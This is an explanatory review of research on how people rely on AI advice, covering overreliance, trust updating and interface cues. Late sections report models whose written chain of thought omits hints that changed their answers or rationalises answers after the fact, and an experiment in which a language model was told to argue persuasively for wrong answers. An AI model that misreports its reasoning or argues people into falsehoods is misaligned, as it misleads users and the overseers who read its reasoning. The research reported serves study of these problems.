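Most experiments on AI advice don't give people the option of saying they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studies that option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle the heroine of an Italian comedy drives, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI system, and the others had none. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers.

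In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with AI declined 6% of the time. When the experiment was repeated with stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments added a version with money at stake, in which a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
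|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, experiment 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, experiment 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, experiment 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, experiment 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Answered correctly, experiment 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Answered correctly, experiment 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the versions without money, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people had the AI. In Experiment 2, people's average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The drop from 44% to 3% came from a different experiment.

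Accuracy fell almost entirely because the study used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so anyone who followed it would be wrong too. Of the 18 stored answers, one or two would have passed the researchers' marking (they accepted "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle), so a participant who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%. People who had the AI and no money at stake scored about the same, between 7% and 11%. The researchers also tried three newer commercial models, which were often right on these questions, though all three got the one about the vehicle wrong. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore measures how closely people follow a chatbot, not how much harm a typical chatbot does.

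The questions' effect on the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers is less obvious. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was bad, the drop can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants couldn't have known the advice was bad, since nobody told them whether their answers were right, and in everyday life a chatbot is a reasonable thing to consult about a film. If the AI were usually right, fewer people saying "I don't know" would be a benefit. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people would stop saying it to the same degree with such an AI.

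In the experiment with money, answering paid off whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People with the AI put their confidence at about 74 on average, so answering was sensible given what they believed. But that belief was wrong, and by the payment rule it cost them about 6 cents a question, against about 1 cent for people without AI. This mistake looks like the calibration gap again.

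Reasonable trust in a tool doesn't explain all of the findings. People without AI got more than a quarter of the answers right, so following the AI must have led some participants to miss questions they could have answered correctly themselves. With 10 cents at stake in experiment 3, people asked for the same advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and got more right. At least some of the copying was therefore due to a lack of effort, although most of it continued despite the stakes.

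### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random with equal probability, with a short justification.

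In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants with access to a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. The average confidence of people with access was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone.

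Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result. Psychologists often divide thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3 that can replace both.

The random design gives a fairer picture of harms and benefits than the film questions do. People with the chatbot averaged about 51% correct across the two kinds of puzzle, compared with 46% for people alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people kept using it the same way, access would raise accuracy once the chatbot was right on more than about 36% of puzzles. Surrender in this sense can raise accuracy and still be a problem, because people accepted wrong answers almost as readily as right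 ones.

Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that a person followed as surrender, but their data don't fully support that label because they didn't record what the person thought first. The faulty chatbot gave the intuitive wrong answer, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many participants who followed it had probably fallen for the same answer already, and Schemmer and colleagues would leave those cases out. Others may have read the justification, thought about it and found it convincing. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm than the 80% figure.

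In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but didn't clearly change how selectively they followed it. In a third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and also accepted slightly more of its right ones.

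In a signal detection analysis, participants without pay and feedback had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3 and a response bias (c) of about 1.0, meaning they could barely tell good answers from bad and leaned heavily towards accepting. Those with pay and feedback had a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8, so they were much better at telling the two apart but only a little more sceptical in general. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few people who consult a chatbot at work learn within seconds whether it was right.

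Across the three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time. In the remaining 7% of cases, they rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one.

### Who accepts too much

Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did better on a short intelligence test, were less affected by whether the chatbot was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of 0.43 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in what people did, a good deal more than Patton found for trust in automation.

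The task matters at least as much. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of wrong answers when they had nothing to gain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time, or 38% when it came with an explanation. The clinicians in Choudhury's study rejected half of the wrong recommendations. The dermatologists, by contrast, seldom gave up a right diagnosis because of wrong advice.

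### Right advice that people turn down

Older research found that people tend to give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. The dermatologists who held firm against bad advice also rejected most of the corrections that would have helped them.

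The difference may arise because people overrely on AI where they know little and underrely where they know a lot, or think they do. A dermatologist looking at a skin lesion has years of training and a diagnosis already in mind, while someone asked about the colour of a cartoon turtle has a vague memory or none, so they rely on the AI's answer. This explanation fits the evidence above, but the experiments also differ in their participants, format and AI system, so they don't test it directly.

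*Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI, and so missed help they needed. People may also avoid a system after seeing it make mistakes.

People can also underrely on AI by not consulting it at all. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants left the chatbot closed on 46% of the puzzles for which it would have given the right answer. The two rates don't include these cases, because people who never see the advice can't accept or reject it. In the second experiment, 170 of 485 people used the chatbot once or not at all. Without a time limit, these people solved 52% of the puzzles, while those who used it more often solved 80% when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, or about 50% overall. The two groups did about equally well because the chatbot was wrong half the time, but with a more accurate chatbot, the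 people who rarely used it would have done much worse than the others.

### Does a person with AI do better than AI alone?

If people accepted only correct advice, a person and an AI system together would do better than either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

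Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to beat either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Results were significantly better when people created something, such as a piece of writing, though few experiments tested this. Most of the AI systems studied predate current chatbots.

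Requiring a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. When a hospital or bank needs a person to take responsibility for a decision, the relevant comparison is with the person alone, whom the combination usually outperforms. People also don't always know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better at a given task.

Later work hasn't found a dependable way to stop people relying on AI too much or too little. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that people often can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, and that support such as explanations has rarely produced the expected gains. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies reported that changing the system or the procedure made reliance more appropriate, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate and six found no clear effect.

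Shaw and Nave's figures suggest why a person and a good AI together can do worse than the AI alone. In their first experiment, people who opened the chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. If the chatbot is right half the time, 100 answers produce about ten justified rejections and four mistaken ones. If it is right 90% of the time, the same rejection rates produce two justified rejections and nearly seven mistaken ones. The two are equal when the chatbot is right about 73% of the time, and above that people would do better never to overrule it. People may well overrule a better system less often, which would change the break-even point. But as a system improves, its errors become rarer, and a person has to be better at recognising them for overruling it to help.

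## How does trust change as people watch a system succeed and fail?

Each time someone can check a system's answer, they learn a little about how far to trust it. The simplest way to use this evidence is to count the right and wrong answers and take the share that are right as an estimate of the system's reliability. Statisticians describe such an estimate with a Beta distribution based on the two counts. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses one to model how a person's trust in a robot rises and falls after each task. The estimate covers only trust based on performance, and it gives a benchmark for judging how people revise their trust.

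### Keeping count

Suppose a bookkeeper starts using an AI tool to sort invoices and checks each result herself. She knows nothing about the tool, so she begins as if she had already seen it sort two invoices correctly and two incorrectly. This Beta(2,2) prior puts the tool's reliability at 0.50. The tool then sorts 18 of 20 invoices correctly, which raises her estimate to 20/24, or 0.83. Later, the developer replaces the model behind the tool, and the new version is right only half the time. After eight more invoices, four right and four wrong, her estimate is still 24/32, or 0.75.

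If she had learned of the replacement, she could have cut her old counts to a tenth that day, from 20 and 4 to 2 and 0.4. The same eight invoices would then have lowered her estimate to 6/10.4, or 0.58.

| | Right answers counted | Wrong answers counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 18 right and 2 wrong | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Tool changes, then 4 right and 4 wrong, old counts kept | 24 | 8 | 0.75 |
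| Tool changes, then 4 right and 4 wrong, old counts cut to a tenth | 6 | 4.4 | 0.58 |

The bookkeeper who kept her old counts did the sums correctly but wrongly assumed that all 28 invoices came from the same system. Accumulated trust is sound only while the system stays the same, and the longer the record, the more slowly the estimate adjusts to a change. She would need 56 invoices from the new version before her estimate fell to 0.60, compared with about six if she had cut the old counts.

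Discounting past evidence can also mislead her. If she cut her counts when the tool had not changed, one wrong answer would lower her estimate from 0.83 to 0.59, whereas with the full record it would fall only to 0.80. So she should discount the past only when she has reason to think the tool has changed, and she may have no such reason if the developer doesn't announce the change.

The benchmark also makes two predictions about ordinary use. First, a failure should lower trust in a mostly reliable system by more than a success raises it. At 20 right and 4 wrong, the next wrong answer lowers the estimate by 3.3 percentage points, and the next right one raises it by 0.7. Second, the order of events should not affect the final estimate. An error on the first invoice would lower the bookkeeper's estimate from 0.50 to 0.40, a much bigger drop, but after 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones her estimate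 would be 0.83 whenever the errors came.

### How people revise their trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how people's trust in an automated aid changed from trial to trial. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one they had not. For each pair, participants picked the picture they thought they had seen, saw the aid's suggestion, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

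Trust rose by between 1.2 and 1.9 points on average after a right suggestion and fell by between 3.7 and 5.0 after a wrong one. The benchmark predicts much of this difference, though researchers often describe it as a negativity bias. If an aid is right 75% of the time, it succeeds three times for every failure, so trust can settle only if one failure lowers it about as much as three successes raise it. After 40 pairs, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%. A trust rating isn't a probability, but these people ended up with a reasonable sense of which aids deserved more trust.

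The number of successes and failures doesn't fully explain how participants' trust changed. Trust fell by 5.0 points when a wrong suggestion led someone to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 points when they ignored the wrong suggestion and kept their right answer. A right suggestion also raised trust more when it corrected a person's mistake than when it confirmed their answer. People also differ in how they revise their trust. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted separate weights for successes and failures to each participant's ratings and found three distinct types of trust dynamics.

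*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's belief updates directly with the Bayesian benchmark. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on ten grammar problems, ten travel plans and ten questions about images, in varying order. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the image questions, and participants learned the right answer every time. Before each set, they estimated the assistant's accuracy and said what their estimate would be after one success or one failure. For example, someone who starts at 50% and would move to 60% after a success or 40% after a failure has a Beta(2,2) prior. The researchers used these answers to compute how far each person's belief should move by that person's own standard.

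On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same team's reanalysis of the data, found that this average combined two very different responses. After 67% of the problems, people's stated belief did not change at all. When it did change, it moved almost as far as the benchmark required. That second result makes people look better at updating than they are, because it excludes every case in which they failed to respond. Some beliefs may also have changed without being reported, since someone whose belief goes from 70% to 72% may not bother to move the slider. But the people who never moved it in 30 problems weren't already well informed. Their beliefs were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end, while everyone else cut their error from about 30 points to 21.

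People also carried beliefs from one task into the next. Those who finished a set with a belief 10 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A new user can't know that an assistant's skill at grammar doesn't predict its skill at planning travel, and it is sensible to guess that a single system will perform somewhat similarly across tasks. That guess misled people here because the experimenters had made the assistant's accuracy so different across tasks.

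### Early errors and easy errors

An early error should cause a large drop in trust because people have little other evidence, but its effect should fade as evidence builds up, since the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. Few studies show whether it does fade. In Rejc's master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (2026), 18 people carried out tasks with instructions from a language model on an augmented-reality display. Trust fell after early mistakes and then levelled off, and it was lower than in a companion study with accurate instructions. People who kept more trust followed more of the wrong instructions and, judging by their eye movements, checked less. The study is small, but *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) also reports earlier evidence that good and bad first impressions affect how people later rely on a system.

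Dreyfuss and Raux found that an error on an easy task lowers people's expectations of a system more than an error on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people judged a predictive program less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible". When Anthis and colleagues had people bid to use a diagram tool, they found no clear difference, but an exploratory analysis suggested that easy errors may have put off people who rarely or never follow news and other content about AI. Perhaps people who follow AI more closely already expected its performance to be uneven.

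The same bids suggest that people underreact to the number of errors. With 50 cents at stake, a try was worth about 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten, if the tool kept making errors at the rate they had seen. The average bid fell by 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent fall in value. Bids also reflected the trouble of writing instructions for the tool, which may explain why they were low, but not why they changed so little.

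### An assistant that is always wrong

Giving people an assistant that is never trustworthy is a strong test of whether they revise their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Participants were told only that it might not always be correct.

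In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer four times, twice or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The second, with 128 students, left out this feedback. In both, the fifth question was one on which the participant had been close to guessing. The third, with 420 students, varied the feedback at random and made the test harder. This time the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average.

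| Share who adopted the assistant's answer on the fifth question | Right four times before | Right twice before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant confident and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant confident and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |

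With feedback, people relied less on the assistant that had been wrong, but not by as much as they should have. Someone who starts with a Beta(2,2) prior and sees four failures should put the assistant's chance of being right at 2/8, or 0.25. When there are only two possible answers, the one it doesn't recommend is then more likely to be correct. Yet 61% of the unsure participants followed its advice, although the researchers estimated that only about 40% would have switched by chance. These participants recognised its poor record, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

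This is partly because each conversation brought a new argument, and an argument can sway people even when they distrust its source. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a line stating the assistant's answer. Across all conditions, 17% of them adopted the answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it with the assistant. Among those who saw only the line and had already seen the answer be wrong four times, 6% adopted it.

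Without feedback, a bad record made no measurable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). This is understandable, because people who never learn which answers were right can't count the assistant's mistakes. They could still draw on their own knowledge. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with participants on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it wasn't. But they didn't carry their doubts about individual answers over to the assistant itself. The design made this unusually hard, because the researchers chose the four questions so that each participant had been confidently wrong on two of them and the assistant agreed with the participant on two. Agreement therefore gave no clue to how good the assistant was. People who ask a chatbot about their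 own trade can judge it better by whether it agrees with them.

After being right four times, the assistant talked 67% of those participants out of a right answer they had been nearly certain of, which shows how much influence a good record can have. Like the bookkeeper, they were judging the system by a record that no longer described it.

The experiments probably overstate how easily people are led in daily life. Most participants were students, nobody paid them for right answers, and the model was instructed to persuade them. Still, people rarely get such prompt, clear feedback outside a laboratory, and even the participants who got it couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Those whose assistant was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

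### Do people shun algorithms or defer to them?

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion". *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises their finding that people were especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. It is reasonable to lose some trust in an adviser after an error, but not to prefer one who made more errors. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

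The most important difference is that Dietvorst's effect appeared after participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's participants judged advice without seeing a record of errors. So both findings can be true of the same person, who starts with high expectations of a machine and lowers them sharply when it fails. Anthis and colleagues note that it also matters whether the task seems objective or a matter of taste, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether it is described as a novice or an expert.

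The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this account. Participants recruited online discussed the questions with either a language model or another person, and all received feedback. Nobody told them which they had, but 94% of those with the model guessed correctly. At the first disagreement, before the adviser had any track record, the model persuaded people 83% of the time and the human 50%. When the adviser was right on only two of the first four questions, the model's persuasion rate fell from 74% on the first question to 55% on the last, and the human's fell from 50% to 45%. Errors reduced the model's persuasiveness more, as aversion would predict, but it remained more persuasive than the human.

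A record without errors added little to the model's initial advantage. Its success rose from 83% to 90%, which could be chance, though a different comparison that allowed for how often it was arguing for the truth found a rise from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up from low trust. If so, Beta(2,2) is too sceptical a starting point for most people who open a chatbot today, and what matters most is whether they find out that it was wrong.

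### Adapting the assistant to the user's trust

If people accept too many of an assistant's answers when their trust is high and reject too many when it is low, the assistant could try to compensate. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with school science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. When a person's trust rating fell below 5 out of 10, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong.

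In a test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, adapting to people's trust reduced both kinds of error. When trust was low, it cut the share of right answers that people rejected from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, it cut the share of wrong answers that they accepted from 56% to 42%. These figures cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's. Explanations that appeared every time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse, possibly because people saw more misleading ones. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

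The rule responds to whether trust is high or low, regardless of whether it is justified. A user with good reason to distrust a poor assistant would get extra arguments in its favour. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a better rule would compare the user's trust with the assistant's actual reliability, and they warn against using such methods to manipulate people.

The assistant relied on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few users of a real product would do, so the researchers tried to infer trust from the record of each session instead. One method used the assistant's accuracy over the last five problems. Another kept a running score that rose or fell with each outcome and gradually gave older outcomes less weight, a gentler form of the bookkeeper's discount. The best of the five methods, a statistical model fitted to 45 other sessions, produced estimates that correlated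 at 0.51 with the trust people reported. None of the methods could reliably identify the moments when trust was very high or very low. On the usual measure, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.5 at most, about the score of a detector that misses half of those moments and raises one false alarm for each one it catches.

The data from Biswas and colleagues suggest one reason for this. Two people can watch the same successes and failures and report quite different beliefs, because they started with different ones and many reports don't change at all. A real assistant would also have less information than these methods did, since the experiment revealed the right answer after every problem and most chatbot conversations never do.

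## Which interface cues help people judge, and which mislead them?

Most chatbot users never learn which answers were right, so they have to judge each one by what appears on the screen. An interface cue is anything on the screen that they use to judge an answer, such as a confidence score, an "I'm not sure", an explanation, a link to a source, a display of the system's reasoning or a warning. A cue can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can just make them more or less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

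### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right, shown as a percentage or a label such as "high" or "low". It should help people decide which answers to check. If an aid is right 95% of the time when its score is high and 50% of the time when it is low, a user can accept the high-scoring answers and check the rest. People respond to scores in roughly this way. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people were more likely to trust advice with a score above 80% and more sceptical of advice with a score below 60%.

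Showing an AI system's confidence helps only if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. Ten of the suggestions were right. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

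The suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label was helpful and by 2 points where it was misleading. The odds in this table show how closely people followed the labels. Odds of 1 would mean that people followed the labels as often as they resisted them.

| | Label "high" | Label "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of giving up a right answer for a wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.14 |
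| Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite a right suggestion | 0.53 | 5.96 |

A low-confidence label on a correct suggestion did the most harm, because people who had started with a wrong answer rejected the suggestion far more often than they accepted it.

Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "well-calibrated" and the misleading ones "miscalibrated", but they judge each puzzle separately, while calibration normally describes many answers together. If a system gives ten answers a score of 80% and eight are right, its scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the two wrong answers would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The researchers varied something closer to discrimination, meaning whether the labels separate right answers from wrong ones. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference. Since every suggestion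 had a label, the experiment can't show whether real scores, which help on some answers and mislead on others, are better than none.

Users' own opinions are a poor guide to which labels help them. On a four-point scale, participants rated suggestions with a high confidence label as more useful than those with a low one (2.48 against 1.87), but they barely distinguished helpful labels from misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09). A company guided by user satisfaction would therefore be tempted to make its system sound confident. Exaggerated confidence is not always harmful. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which it sometimes made people more accurate, because people interpret probabilities poorly. Exaggeration probably helps most when people would otherwise ignore good advice, and Fregosi's results suggest that it is harmful when the advice is wrong.

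### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment with a search tool built on a language model. *PaperTrail* (2026), which reviews such studies, reports that uncertain wording helped reduce overreliance. A later paper from the same group, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), adds that participants in the search experiment rarely clicked the source links. The wording seems to have made people more cautious without leading many of them to check whether the answer was right.

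A small pilot study suggests that the phrase "I'm not sure" can prompt people to check a chatbot's answer. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was unrelated, and half the answers began with the phrase. People opened the source for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. When they opened a source, they accepted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those it didn't.

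The phrase also lowered acceptance overall, from 63% to 57% when the source supported the answer and from 60% to 50% when it was irrelevant. Those drops amount to four and six answers out of 60, so the study is too small to settle much. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 60% of those with a supporting one, although they couldn't have known which kind of source they had.

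The researchers attached "I'm not sure" to right and wrong answers alike, so the phrase couldn't help people tell them apart and could only remind them that any answer might be wrong. A reminder on every answer would probably lose its effect, as alarms do on a hospital ward where most are false. Steyvers and colleagues found that uncertain wording is more informative when it matches the model's internal confidence.

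### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation should let people check the grounds for an answer and so expose a bad one. Before chatbots were common, experiments such as those in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that explanations can make people rely more on an AI system without improving the results they achieve with it. Fregosi and colleagues call one version of this problem the "white-box paradox", in which an explanation convinces people that wrong advice is reliable.

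Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a language model in 2025. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

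| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more when it was wrong than when it was right. This was because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

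Explanations didn't make people less accurate overall here. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, people were correct 44% of the time with the answer alone, 48% with an explanation, 53% with sources and 52% with both. But explanations made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right, 71% of participants wanted to ask one after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. When Theta was wrong, the figures were 65% and 28%, so an explanation satisfied people about as well when it supported a mistake.

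Sources helped even though most people didn't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and people opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, but they were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left their sources closed and 20% for those who had none. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

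The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. They were real, relevant and generally accurate. Sohn and colleagues cite earlier work finding that, in everyday use, about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations fail to support the answer, and that a citation can raise trust even when it is irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes that citations can increase trust when the support is weak. People who don't open a source can't tell whether it is good, so for them a link mostly makes the answer look respectable. Kim's participants responded this way too. Adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised their rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7.

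Contradictions in an explanation can be a useful warning. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. This rests on only three questions, and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those questions may have made people doubt the answers. The 70% is still high, given that the evidence against each answer was on the screen and took only simple arithmetic or careful reading to spot.

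### Does it help to see the reasoning?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Some products show users this text, while others hide or shorten it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that most users therefore have no established way of inspecting it.

A model's written reasoning can look like a record of how it reached its answer without being one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options reduced models' accuracy by up to 36%, while their written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever option they had picked. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", with reasoning to support each answer.

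In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study with the same kinds of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on how acknowledgements are counted, and three methods gave results up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

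Readers also have trouble seeing which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from models' reasoning about simple maths problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They counted the deleted sentence as influential if the later one changed in meaning. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a harsh test, because many of the influences concern the model's wording more than its answer. In one example, the influential sentence was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. A reader could miss that and still spot a mistake in the arithmetic.

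Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step of a model's written reasoning affected its final answer. They had the model continue its reasoning 50 times from each point and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that share. In one solution, two remarks in which the model went back to look for an error read almost alike, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other AI models reading the text could only partly identify the important steps. On easy problems, fewer solutions contained any important step, which suggests that the model had often more or less settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

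Even reasoning that doesn't show how a model reached its answer can be useful, because readers can check whether each step follows from the last, though they may still miss errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this by giving 50 volunteers from university classes the same solutions in six formats, some with one planted error. With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. With the format they most often chose as their favourite, which sets out a plan and then carries it out, they found the faulty step 57% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 19% of correct solutions. Each person judged each format only once for errors, so the difference in false alarms comes down to a few people. Still, the study suggests that plain steps are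 easier to check than more elaborate formats, even though people don't necessarily prefer them.

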